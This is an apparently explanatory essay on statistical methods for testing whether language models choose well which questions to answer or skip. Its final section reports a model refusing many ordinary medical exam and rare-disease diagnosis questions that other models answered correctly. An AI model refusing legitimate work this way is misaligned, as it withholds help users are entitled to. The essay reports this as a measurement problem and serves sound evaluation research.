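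Any two points give a correlation of +1 or −1, but the reversal also occurs with more than two categories. If five categories contain 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% B-type questions, and the rest are A-type, *r* is −0.98. The model still chooses correctly every time, because answering a question it has a 20% chance of getting right would lose an average of 0.6 points, and skipping one it has a 60% chance of getting right would give up an average of 0.2.

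Forced-answer accuracy is 60% in A and 57.5% in B, so it still correlates positively with the answer rate. But if the model had a 30% chance of answering correctly on the harder half of B, it would still skip those questions, and forced-answer accuracy in B would be 62.5%. Both correlations would then be negative. Using forced-answer accuracy prevents the model's choice of questions from affecting measured accuracy, but the answer rate still depends on how many questions are above the threshold, and the average chance of a correct answer does not determine that number.

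Language models do appear to use a threshold, though not a sharp one. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 SimpleQA questions converted to multiple choice. They first made it choose one of four answers and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to them. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time. In a statistical model of these choices, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. The change around that point was gradual, and the fitted curve implies that GPT-4o would still abstain about a quarter of the time at 97% confidence.

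Confidence had roughly ten times the effect on whether the model answered as question difficulty or any measure of the question's wording and subject. This would be expected if the model applied much the same threshold to every topic. Kumaran and colleagues also changed the internal activity associated with confidence in another model, Gemma 3 27B. It abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered confidence as far as they tried, and on 7.0% when they raised it. This is good evidence that confidence affects the decision to answer.

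GPT-4o still chose its questions much less effectively than Model 1. It got 63.7% of all questions right when it had to answer, and 69.1% of those it chose to answer when it could abstain. If it was equally accurate on the chosen questions both times, it had been right on about 60% of the questions it later skipped. Some abstentions may also have been due to a warning in the prompt that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

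### The same problem in tests for police bias

Researchers who test police searches for racial bias call this problem infra-marginality. In their model, an officer searches a driver if the chance of finding contraband, such as drugs or weapons, exceeds a threshold. The search rate corresponds to a language model's answer rate, and the share of searches that find contraband (the hit rate) corresponds to its accuracy on the questions it answers. The economist Gary Becker proposed an "outcome test" that compares such success rates between groups. If searches of Black drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, the test suggests that officers search Black drivers on weaker suspicion.

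*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a simple example of how the test can fail. In it, some white drivers have a 75% chance of carrying contraband and the rest have a 1% chance. For Black drivers the two chances are 50% and 1%. Officers search every driver whose chance is at least 10%, regardless of race. Their hit rate is 75% for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers, so the outcome test indicates bias even though there is none. The test fails because the hit rate is an average over everyone above the threshold, and only drivers close to the threshold would reveal where it lies.

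Looking at search rates as well doesn't solve the problem. Simoiu and colleagues describe two situations in which officers search 71% of one group and 64% of another, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. In the first situation, the search thresholds are 30% for the first group and 35% for the second, so officers are biased against the first group. In the second situation, the thresholds are 30% and 25%, so officers are biased against the second group. Both situations produce the same rates because the second group's chances of carrying contraband are more spread out in the second situation.

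Each group has three unknowns (the average chance, the spread of chances and the threshold) but only two observed rates. Simoiu and colleagues make up the difference with assumptions about how the chances vary between races and police departments. They applied their method to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local departments in North Carolina. In Raleigh, officers searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, with hit rates of 16% and 13%. The estimated threshold was lower for Black drivers (6%) than for white drivers (9%), although the outcome test would suggest bias against white drivers. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, warn that such estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the statistical model. A benchmark analyst can rely less on assumptions, because a forced run directly measures the average chance of being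 right in each category.

Gaebler and Goel also show when search rates and hit rates can be trusted. Suppose an analyst combines the questions from two benchmark categories and sorts them by the model's chance of being right. Their condition requires that, as this chance increases, the share of questions from the first category either never falls or never rises. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. It holds, for example, if the chances in both categories follow beta distributions, a common family for values between 0 and 1, with equal variances but different means.

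If every pair of categories meets this condition and the model uses the same threshold in all of them, a category with higher forced-answer accuracy than another has an answer rate and an accuracy on answered questions that are at least as high. Answer rate and accuracy on answered questions then can't be negatively correlated across categories. Model 1 is a borderline case because it meets the condition but has the same accuracy on answered questions in every category. Categories A and B violate the condition because B contains both the questions the model is least likely to get right and those it is most likely to get right, while all of A's questions fall in between.

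Gaebler and Goel give a less stark example of the violation, with smooth distributions, in which a bank lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It lends to 50% of one group, and 62% of those borrowers repay. It lends to 38% of the other group, and 67% of those borrowers repay. The second group has a lower lending rate and a higher repayment rate, although the bank applies the same threshold to both.

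A negative correlation between answer rate and accuracy on answered questions therefore has two main explanations in the threshold model. The model may use a higher threshold in some categories, which lowers its answer rate there and raises its accuracy on the questions it answers. Or it may use the same threshold everywhere, but its chances of being right may vary more within some categories than within others. Gaebler and Goel proved that, under their condition, a group with a lower decision rate and a higher success rate must face a higher threshold, which would leave only the first explanation. They found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, bar exams, bail and police stops. Benchmark topics could easily violate it, since one topic may mix famous facts with very obscure ones while another contains only moderately difficult questions.

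The threshold model also assumes that a model's confidence matches its real chance of being right. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied image and text classifiers that abstain when their confidence is below a threshold. On all five datasets, average accuracy on the remaining cases rose as the classifiers abstained more. But in a task of identifying hair colour in photographs, accuracy fell in the group where the classifier was weakest, because its more confident answers there were more often wrong. In a task about the logical relation between two sentences, abstaining on half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the weakest group and from 77% to 95% in the next weakest, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. Abstention can therefore widen differences in accuracy, although it removes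 them for Model 1.

### A perfect correlation without choosing questions

Conversely, a model can show a perfect correlation across categories even if it chooses at random which questions to answer within each one. Model 2 does this, with the same answer rates as Model 1.

| Category | Answer rate | Accuracy on answered questions | Accuracy on skipped questions, when forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
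| 2 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 80% | 70% | 70% |

The correlation is +1 for both accuracy on answered questions and forced-answer accuracy. However, its question-level discrimination within categories is zero.

Combining the categories hides this. With 100 questions in each, Model 2 answers 180 and gets 98 right, or 54%. It would get 52 of the 120 skipped questions right, or 43%. Accuracy is higher on the answered questions only because 80 of the 180 come from the model's best category, compared with 20 of the 120 skipped ones. This makes the model appear to choose the questions it is more likely to get right.

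Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe a similar problem in programs that use a language model's internal activity to predict whether its answer will be wrong. If the model is good at science and bad at history, such a program can predict many errors by recognising the subject, without detecting whether the model knows the particular fact. They call this a domain shortcut. On the ParaRel dataset, the accuracy of the language model LLaMA-3-8B tended towards either 0% or 100% depending on the domain, so recognising the domain was enough to make good predictions.

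The same confusion can occur when a model answers each question several times. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. For the first question, nine answers are correct and all ten have a certainty score of 1. For the second, one answer is correct and all ten have a score of 0. The AUROC (the Atlas's measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) is 0.9 across all 20 answers, but only 0.5, or chance level, within each question.

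Zhou and colleagues tested five models on mathematics and science questions with four measures of certainty. For every model and measure, averaged over the datasets, certainty was better for identifying the questions a model was likely to get right than for separating right from wrong answers to the same question. GPT-OSS-20B's certainty was close to chance on the second task. A score calculated from all the answers together would have hidden this difference.

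Real models are unlikely to behave exactly like Model 2. In Cacioli's Atlas, the average AUROC was above 0.65 in all six domains. But a high correlation across categories is not evidence that a model chooses well among the questions within a category.

### The ecological fallacy

Inferring a relationship between individuals from a relationship between groups is called the ecological fallacy. Sociologists who wanted to study individuals often had only figures for areas, so they correlated the areas' percentages instead. Robinson criticised this practice in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950).

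Robinson used the 1930 US census to show how misleading group-level correlations can be about individuals. Among individuals aged ten and over, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203. Between the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents, it was 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across nine larger regions. About 10% of people born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the United States, which gives a small positive correlation of 0.118 between being born abroad and being illiterate. Across the nine regions, however, the correlation was negative (−0.619), meaning that regions with a higher percentage of immigrants tended to have lower illiteracy.

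Robinson's explanation applies to benchmarks. Suppose a model attempts 50 of the 100 questions in a category and would get 50 of the 100 right if it had to answer them all. The number it both attempts and gets right could be anything from 0 to 50. At 50 it chooses perfectly, at 25 its choices are no better than random, and at 0 it attempts only questions it gets wrong. Every case gives the same answer rate and forced-answer accuracy, so the category appears at the same point when the two are plotted against each other.

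The relationship between the two levels can be written exactly. Let *D* be 1 if the model answers a question and 0 if it skips it, and let *Y* be 1 if it would get the question right when forced and 0 otherwise. If *A* and *F* are the answer rate and forced-answer accuracy in each category, then

Cov(*D*, *Y*) = E[Cov(*D*, *Y* | category)] + Cov(*A*, *F*).

The left side is the covariance across all questions. The first term on the right is the average covariance within categories, which is positive if the model answers the questions it is more likely to get right. The second is the covariance between categories, which is positive if the model answers more often in categories where it is more accurate. Both terms weight each category in proportion to its number of questions. Robinson's formula expresses the same relationship in terms of correlations.

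| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of answer rate with forced-answer accuracy | +1 | +1 |
| Covariance within categories | 0.149 | 0 |
| Covariance between categories | 0.019 | 0.027 |
| Total covariance | 0.168 | 0.027 |
| Accuracy on answered questions, all categories | 80% | 54% |
| Accuracy on skipped questions, all categories | 10% | 43% |

The total covariance equals the difference between the last two rows, multiplied by both the share of questions answered (0.6) and the share skipped (0.4). Choosing questions within categories accounts for 89% of the covariance for Model 1 and none of it for Model 2. The correlation with forced-answer accuracy is +1 for both models, so it doesn't show whether a model chooses its questions well or at random.

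The between-category part of the covariance is usually small. It equals *r* times the standard deviations of *A* and *F*, so if both standard deviations are 10 percentage points, it can't exceed 0.01. Suppose a model attempts about half of the questions and would get about half right if it answered them all. With a within-category correlation *φ* of 0.5, its within-category covariance is about 0.125. The between-category part would then be at most about 7% of the total, even if the correlation across categories were perfect.

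Robinson concluded that researchers could not substitute correlations between areas for correlations between individuals. Many of the sociologists had no alternative because the individual data were unavailable. An analyst with a benchmark's question-level results can calculate both parts directly or estimate them with a regression.

### When the category correlation is enough

The category correlation is still useful because it is easy to compute and helps people who make decisions by topic. An analyst needs only two rates for each category, and can take them from published tables without access to individual questions.

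People often have to decide where to use a model before they have a particular question. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) examines how people generalise from what they have seen a model do. It reports that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can perform worse on the tasks people choose for it, because their expectations don't match its strengths. A law firm that notices a model answering tax questions readily may give it more tax work. This would be sensible with Model 2, because its accuracy rises from 30% in the category with the lowest answer rate to 70% in the one with the highest. The decision would be sensible even though the model chooses at random within each category.

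Zhou and colleagues' work illustrates that such coarse information can be valuable. They used a model's certainty early in its reasoning to decide how many answers to generate for each question, and its certainty near the end to weight the answers in a vote. Compared with a majority vote over 256 answers to every question, this cut the amount of generated text by 82.4% and raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54%. The savings came from the first step, which only required distinguishing easy questions from hard ones, not right answers from wrong ones.

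Seo and colleagues object that predictions based on domain do not reflect awareness of what a model knows and can fail on new data. The first objection matters little to the law firm, which needs reliable predictions, whatever they are based on. The second is more serious because the firm's tax questions may be more obscure than the benchmark's. The model's accuracy could then be much lower than 70%, and a model that chooses at random which questions to answer would not compensate by skipping the harder ones.

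A model that is both cautious and good at judging its chances is also likely to show only a weak correlation between its answer rate and its accuracy on answered questions. If it answers only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right, its accuracy on answered questions must be between 90% and 100% in every category. Sampling noise can easily hide differences that small. Users have little need for the answer rate as a warning in this case, because the model's answers are reliable in every category.

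## How can selective answering be tested question by question?

A category's answer rate and accuracy can't show whether the model chose to answer the questions in it that it would get right. A direct test records, for each question, whether the model chose to answer and whether its answer is correct when it has to give one. For the questions it skipped, this means asking again and requiring an answer.

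### Comparing answered and skipped questions

The simplest test compares accuracy on the questions a model chose to answer with its forced accuracy on those it skipped. In the law example from the first section, the results form a two-by-two table:

| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| Skipped, then forced | 5 | 35 | 12.5% |

If the model had skipped questions at random, the two accuracies would differ only by chance. They differ by 62.5 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/60 + 0.125 × 0.875/40), or 7.7 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The model withheld 35 wrong answers and 5 right ones.

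Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, apply a version of this test to models they trained to abstain. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, changes the scoring in reinforcement learning, a type of training that makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *λ* points. A model then scores best on average by answering only when its chance of being right is above *λ*/(1 + *λ*), which is 50% for *λ* = 1 and 91% for *λ* = 10. When *λ* = 0, a wrong answer loses no points, and the resulting model almost never abstains.

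Researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult mathematics problems, giving each copy a different penalty, *λ*. For each penalised copy, they collected the problems on which it abstained in at least half of 16 attempts, then checked how well the unpenalised copy (*λ* = 0) did on them. The *λ* = 1 copy abstained that often on 154 of 2,538 problems. The unpenalised copy got 33.6% of these right, compared with 88.5% of all the problems.

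The 88.5% includes the skipped problems. The table adds the accuracy on answered questions alone, calculated from the published figures, for mathematics and for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 4,183 medical exam questions. All accuracies are for the *λ* = 0 copy.

| Questions and penalty | Share skipped | Accuracy on skipped questions | Accuracy on the rest | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
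| Mathematics, *λ* = 1 | 6% | 33.6% | 92% | 88.5% |
| Mathematics, *λ* = 10 | 35% | 75.2% | 96% | 88.5% |
| Medicine, *λ* = 1 | 48% | 37.6% | 62% | 50.1% |
| Medicine, *λ* = 5 | 95% | 47.6% | 94% | 50.1% |

In the last row, the gap in accuracy between answered and skipped questions is about 46 points. Comparing the skipped questions with all questions (47.6% against 50.1%) makes abstention look almost random, because the skipped questions make up 95% of the set. In general, the gap between all questions and skipped ones equals the gap between answered and skipped ones multiplied by the answer rate, so it shrinks as a model skips more, however well it chooses which questions to skip.

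The *λ* = 10 copy skipped many mathematics problems that the *λ* = 0 copy could solve. Skipping them was still the better policy under the *λ* = 10 penalty, because answering them as the *λ* = 0 copy did would have earned 75 points per 100 problems for right answers and lost 246 for wrong ones.

A different copy supplied the forced answers, so this test shows only that the skipped problems were hard for a closely related model. The copy that skipped them might have done better or worse. Pan and colleagues avoid this problem by forcing the abstaining model itself to answer.

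A model may also skip a question on one attempt and answer it on the next. Mohamadi and colleagues trained other copies on logic puzzles and asked the *λ* = 1 copy again whenever it abstained, up to 64 attempts in all. Its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5% of puzzles, while correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, so it eventually solved about four in five of the puzzles it had first skipped. Because a single run shows only one of the model's possible decisions, it is more accurate to say that the model has some probability of skipping each question.

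### The Refusal Index

The gap between answered and skipped questions also depends on how many questions a model skips and how hard the questions are. In the table above, it ranges from 21 to 58 points across one family of models on the same mathematics problems. Pan and colleagues designed the Refusal Index, where "refusal" means abstention rather than policy refusal, to compare models that abstain at different rates.

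For each question, a model has some probability of abstaining and, when it must answer, some probability of being wrong. The index is Spearman's correlation between these two probabilities across questions. It is +1 if the model is always more likely to abstain on the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two are unrelated. Because the index uses only ranks, it doesn't change if a model becomes more likely to abstain on every question, as long as the questions keep the same order from least to most likely to be skipped.

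The formal definition in the paper counts an abstention as an error, which would build in a correlation, but the calculation uses forced answers and so avoids this. It has four steps, shown here with the law example:

1. The two passes give the share of questions skipped, *s* = 0.40, the forced error rate, *e* = 0.50, and the two-by-two table.
2. The probabilities are unobserved, so the method assumes that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's tendency to skip it and one for its tendency to get it wrong. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is *ρ*. This assumption is called a Gaussian copula. The model skips a question if the first score exceeds Φ⁻¹(1 − *s*) and gets it wrong if the second exceeds Φ⁻¹(1 − *e*), where Φ⁻¹ gives the point on the normal curve with that share of the distribution below it. These thresholds are 0.25 and 0.
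3. The analyst finds the *ρ* that makes the observed table most probable. If *ρ* were 0, the model would skip and get wrong 0.40 × 0.50 = 20% of the questions. The observed 35% requires a *ρ* of about 0.84.
4. The formula (6/π) × arcsin(*ρ*/2) converts *ρ* to Spearman's coefficient, which gives an index of 0.82.

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models on five datasets. Some of their SimpleQA results are below.

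| Model | Questions skipped | Accuracy on answered questions | Refusal Index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93% | 37% | 0.52 (0.41 to 0.63) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 58% | 0.52 (0.45 to 0.60) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 32% | 0.42 (0.36 to 0.49) |
| Qwen3-235B | 36% | 59% | 0.33 (0.30 to 0.37) |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 36% | 0.28 (0.19 to 0.37) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41% | 14% | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.20) |

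Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B were almost equally accurate on the questions they answered, but Claude Sonnet 4 was better at choosing which questions to answer. Qwen3-235B reached similar accuracy mainly by knowing more. Across all 16 models, accuracy explained only about 24% of the variation in the average index, and a model's developer predicted the average index better than model size did.

To check whether the index simply measures caution, Pan and colleagues gave five models four prompts that encouraged abstention to different degrees. Between the least and most cautious runs, the index rose or fell by an average of 18% of its mean, while accuracy on answered questions changed by 49%. Most of the instability came from one model, Gemma-3-12B, whose index changed by 42%. Its SimpleQA result is also unreliable because the paper gives an index of 0.25, which lies outside its reported interval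 of −0.07 to 0.19.

Between models, the index is less independent of how often a model abstains. In the SimpleQA results, the two have a correlation of about 0.5. Developers who train models to abstain more may also train them to abstain more accurately, or the method may not fully remove the effect of the abstention rate.

The index also ranks models less consistently than accuracy does. Across eight test settings, agreement between rankings (where 1 is perfect) was 0.47 for the index, 0.87 for overall accuracy and 0.25 for random values. After adjustment for accuracy and abstention rates, agreement was almost unchanged for the index, at 0.49, but fell to 0.39 for overall accuracy. So the index measures something the other scores don't, but only moderately consistently.

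The method's main assumption is the Gaussian copula. Pan and colleagues report that it fitted the SimpleQA tables better than three alternatives. However, once the two thresholds are fixed, a two-by-two table has only one free number left, which a copula with one adjustable parameter can normally match exactly. The alternatives should therefore have fitted equally well, except where the association was negative, which two of them can't represent in their usual form. The reported differences probably come from how the researchers fitted the copulas. The index's stability across prompts is better evidence for the assumption, because a poor assumption would tend to make the index change with the abstention rate.

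Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the index needs many questions. Their interval for Qwen2.5-72B on SimpleQA runs from 0.45 to 0.53, a margin of error of about ±0.04. If that result rests on all 4,326 questions, the margin would grow to about ±0.22 for a topic of 143 questions and ±0.31 for one of 71. A separate index for each AA-Omniscience topic would therefore be mostly noise. The index is also undefined when a model skips no questions. The published code returns 0 in that case, which a reader could mistake for a sign that the model skips at random.

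### AUROC

The Metacognitive Profile Atlas applied AUROC to stated confidence, but any score that ranks questions will work. AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counted as half. Suppose a model's answers to ten questions, from most to least confident, are right, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong and wrong. The right answer has the higher confidence in 22 of the 25 pairs, so AUROC is 0.88.

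The decision to answer or skip can serve as a two-valued score. In the law example, the model answered 45 of the 50 questions it could get right (90%) and 15 of the 50 it would get wrong (30%). AUROC is then (1 + 0.90 − 0.30)/2, or 0.80. A graded score is more informative because it also ranks the questions within the answered and skipped groups.

Pan and colleagues scored each SimpleQA question by asking it 100 times and recording how often the model answered. Across models, the AUROC of this score correlated at 0.85 with the Refusal Index. This supports the index, which uses two passes and a small fraction of the compute to infer what the 100 samples measure directly. If all 16 models were included, Fisher's interval for the correlation would run from about 0.61 to 0.95.

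AUROC can also show that a model's confidence helps predict its errors, even if the model never abstains. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions without an option to decline. It measured confidence as the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. These probabilities were consistently too high, but usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Average AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. A model that was always 90% confident when right and 80% confident when wrong would be badly calibrated but have an AUROC of 1.

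In that study, more accurate models also had higher AUROC (*r* = 0.83), whereas accuracy only weakly predicted the Refusal Index. The two results are not directly comparable, since the models and question formats differed. But they are compatible, because AUROC based on internal probabilities measures what information a model has about its errors, while the Refusal Index measures how well the model uses that information when deciding whether to answer. Plaut and colleagues used this information to withhold answers below a confidence threshold, which they chose with only 20 labelled questions. This substantially improved scores when wrong answers were penalised.

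### Risk–coverage curves

Researchers plot a risk–coverage curve to show the error rate a user would face, which AUROC doesn't give. Coverage is the answer rate, and risk is the share of answered questions that the model gets wrong. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), the study of this trade-off goes back to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should reject a case, and El-Yaniv and Wiener gave it its modern form in 2010.

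For the ten answers above, risk is zero if the model gives only its three most confident answers. It rises to 20% at five answers, 29% at seven and 50% at ten. The average risk over all ten levels is 0.24, which approximates the area under the curve (AURC). If confidence were unrelated to correctness, risk would be about 50% at every level.

The curve helps most when two models answer different shares of the questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, describe one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first gives fewer wrong answers and the second gives more right ones, but this doesn't show which is better at choosing which questions to answer, because the second might also be 99% accurate on its most confident 5%. The researchers therefore compare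 risk at the same coverage.

Even at the same coverage, a lower risk can come from better answers instead of better choices. If *e* is the forced error rate, *A* is the answer rate and *W* is the share of skipped questions the model would have got wrong, then

risk = *e*/*A* − *W* × (1 − *A*)/*A*.

In the law example, this is 0.50/0.60 − 0.875 × 0.40/0.60 = 0.25. When training also changes the answers, the formula gains another term for the errors that training corrects minus the correct answers it makes wrong.

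Zhang and colleagues used this to study TruthRL, a training method with the same rewards as Reinforced Hesitation at *λ* = 1. They compared it with leaving the model untrained and withholding its least confident answers. Of the questions TruthRL's models skipped, the untrained models would have got 84.3% wrong on average. When answers were instead withheld using a strong confidence measure, based on how much the meaning of repeated answers varied, the figure was 84.6%. TruthRL still had lower risk because it improved the answers themselves. A model trained to abstain may therefore give fewer wrong answers without being better at deciding when to abstain.

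For the same reason, AURC alone is a poor test of selective answering. A model that gets 90% of questions right and ranks the questions at random has an AURC of 0.10, better than the 0.24 in the ten-question example. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training purely for accuracy improved AURC in 28 of 36 comparisons, but AUROC fell in many of these. A tester should report AUROC alongside the curve to distinguish a model that better selects which questions to answer from one that is only more accurate.

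Drawing the whole curve requires a confidence score. A model that abstains on its own gives only one point per run, and training it with a different reward may barely move that point. In TruthRL, the answer rate varied by less than 5 percentage points across three rewards in eight of nine settings. Prompts that encourage different degrees of caution can add a few more points to the curve.

Someone who knows how accurate answers need to be can combine risk and coverage into one score. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses coverage × (1 − risk − *τ*), where *τ* is the required accuracy. The law model scores 0.60 × (0.75 − 0.50) = 0.15 if the required accuracy is 50%, but −0.03 if it is 80%. A model that always abstains scores zero, although its risk is undefined.

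### Separating the effects within and between categories

When calculated over all questions at once, all of these measures mix a model's ability to favor its stronger categories with its ability to choose the right questions within a category. Model 2 in the previous section answered more often in its stronger categories but chose questions at random within each one. Its Refusal Index would be zero in each category but about 0.16 over all the questions together, slightly higher than the SimpleQA results for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.12) and GLM-4.5-Air (0.15). An index that low could come entirely from differences between topics, although those two models may well choose better than at random within topics.

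Some published results combine sources in this way. The Refusal Index requires questions with right answers. Two of the datasets in Pan and colleagues' tests have none, so the researchers mixed each with an equal number of ordinary factual questions. The index therefore partly depends on whether the model abstains more in one half than in the other. Plaut and colleagues instead calculated AUROC for each dataset and averaged the results, because pooling would have given small datasets too little weight. Calculating AUROC separately also prevents differences between datasets from raising the result.

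A logistic regression can separate the two effects. Let *D*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers question *i* in category *j* and 0 if it skips it, and let *Y*ᵢⱼ be 1 if its forced answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first version is

logit P(*D*ᵢⱼ = 1) = *α*ⱼ + *βY*ᵢⱼ.

Each category has its own intercept, *α*ⱼ, which accounts for any general tendency to answer more in that category, so the coefficient *β* measures only differences between questions within the same category. Raising *e* (here the constant 2.718) to the power *β* gives an odds ratio, which is 1 if the model chooses at random which questions to answer within a category. In Model 1's first category, for example, 100 questions would include 32 answered and right, 8 answered and wrong, 6 skipped but right when forced, and 54 skipped and wrong when forced. The odds ratio is (32 × 54)/(8 × 6) = 36, and it is the same in the other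 two categories.

The second version also estimates the relationship between categories:

logit P(*D*ᵢⱼ = 1) = *α* + *β*<sub>W</sub>(*Y*ᵢⱼ − *F*ⱼ) + *β*<sub>B</sub>*F*ⱼ + *u*ⱼ.

*F*ⱼ is forced-answer accuracy in category *j*, and *u*ⱼ allows for differences between categories that accuracy doesn't explain. *β*<sub>W</sub> measures how the model chooses which questions to answer within a category, and *β*<sub>B</sub> measures whether it answers more often in categories where it is more accurate.

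| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio for right against wrong, within categories | 36 | 1 |
| Change in the odds of answering per 10 points of category accuracy | × 2.7 | × 1.6 |
| Odds ratio over all questions, ignoring categories | 36 | 1.6 |

The regression shows that Model 2's willingness to answer depends on the subject but not on the individual question. The same regression would be useful for the logic puzzles in Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments. Copies trained with moderate penalties abstained on 5–15% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. A model could produce much of that difference by recognising complicated puzzles, even if it couldn't tell whether it had solved a particular one. Treating easy and hard puzzles as two categories would show whether the model also chose well which puzzles to answer among those of similar difficulty.

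Like the category correlation, the between-category coefficient is imprecise when there are few categories. Shared errors also distort both when the categories are small, so *F*ⱼ should again come from a separate half of the questions. The within-category coefficient is usually more precise because it combines evidence from every category except those where the model answers everything or skips everything. With very small categories, the separate intercepts in the first version also exaggerate *β* somewhat. Conditional logistic regression corrects this by comparing questions only within each category, taking the number answered there as given.

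A single *β* also assumes that the model is equally good at choosing which questions to answer in every category. An analyst can let *β* vary by category to test, for example, whether a model tends to skip the questions it would get wrong in geography but not in law. Few benchmarks have enough questions for this, because each category needs enough answered and skipped questions both among those the model would get right and among those it would get wrong.

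### When abstention helps some categories more than others

Jones and colleagues, whose classifiers widened the gap between groups by abstaining, developed a way to judge whether abstention treats groups evenly. At each level of caution, they counted the right and wrong predictions the classifier still made. They then defined a reference that keeps the same number of each, drawn at random from all the classifier's right and wrong predictions, regardless of group.

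If the law model followed such a reference, then in every category it would answer 90% of the questions it could get right and 30% of those it would get wrong. In a category with 80% forced-answer accuracy, it would answer 78% of the questions and get 92% of those right. In a category with 30% forced-answer accuracy, it would answer 48% and get 56% of those right. The accuracy gap between the two categories would shrink from 50 points to 36, and the model would answer more often in the category where it was more accurate.

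The real classifiers did substantially worse than this reference in their weakest groups, which contained cases that did not fit a pattern the classifiers had learned. For example, many patients with fluid around the lung have a chest tube, so a classifier may rely on the tube in the X-ray and confidently miss the condition in untreated patients, for whom errors matter most. When Jones and colleagues used group labels in training to make accuracy similar across groups, abstention improved accuracy in every group, but this method requires knowing in advance which groups matter.

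Those 2020 experiments used image classifiers and older language classifiers, so they don't show how large the effect is in current language models. Later work treats the risk as general. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes it to uncertainty being concentrated in groups with little training data. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that abstention based on confidence particularly affects small subgroups, and that checks on broad groups can miss this.

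*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that keeps the error rate in every group below a chosen limit. The model then answers less often in groups where it makes more errors, so the paper advises monitoring answer rates as well as error rates. If such a system kept the error rate in every category close to the same limit, only low answer rates would show which categories were weak, as with Model 1.

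## What besides knowledge changes the answer rate between categories?

A category can have a low answer rate for reasons other than the model's lack of knowledge. The model may refuse some subjects on policy grounds, the question format may encourage it to answer "unknown", or the grader may count hedged replies as non-answers. Any of these raises the correlation between answer rate and accuracy across categories if it lowers answer rates mainly where the model is less accurate, and reduces the correlation if it lowers them mainly where the model is more accurate.

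An influence on answer rates that is unrelated to accuracy weakens the correlation between answer rate and accuracy. If it adds as much variation as knowledge does, a correlation of 0.8 falls to about 0.57. Sampling noise also weakens the correlation when categories are small, but adding questions reduces only the sampling noise. Splitting each category's questions in half doesn't reveal the influence either, because it affects both halves.

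### Policy refusals cluster by topic

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, on eight sets of medical and biological questions. The model refused at least 8% of the questions in six of the sets, including 99.4% in RareBench, which asks for the diagnosis of rare diseases. GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any of the four text-only sets.

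One of those sets, MedQA, has 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and Fable 5 refused 222 of them. The published shares imply that it refused about 30% of the questions from Step 1, which covers basic science, and 3% of the others. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference. Fable 5 was correct on 96.6% of the questions it answered, with only 36 wrong. The three other models all correctly answered the same 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. At most 36 of those 215 are questions it got wrong, so all three models correctly answered at least 179 of the questions it refused.

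Suppose Fable 5 could answer 96.6% of questions correctly both in Step 1 and in the rest. The difference between its answer rates, 70% in Step 1 and 97% in the rest, would then not reflect a difference in accuracy. But because each refusal counts as incorrect, its overall accuracy would be 67% in Step 1 and 94% in the rest, so it would seem to answer more often where it was more capable.

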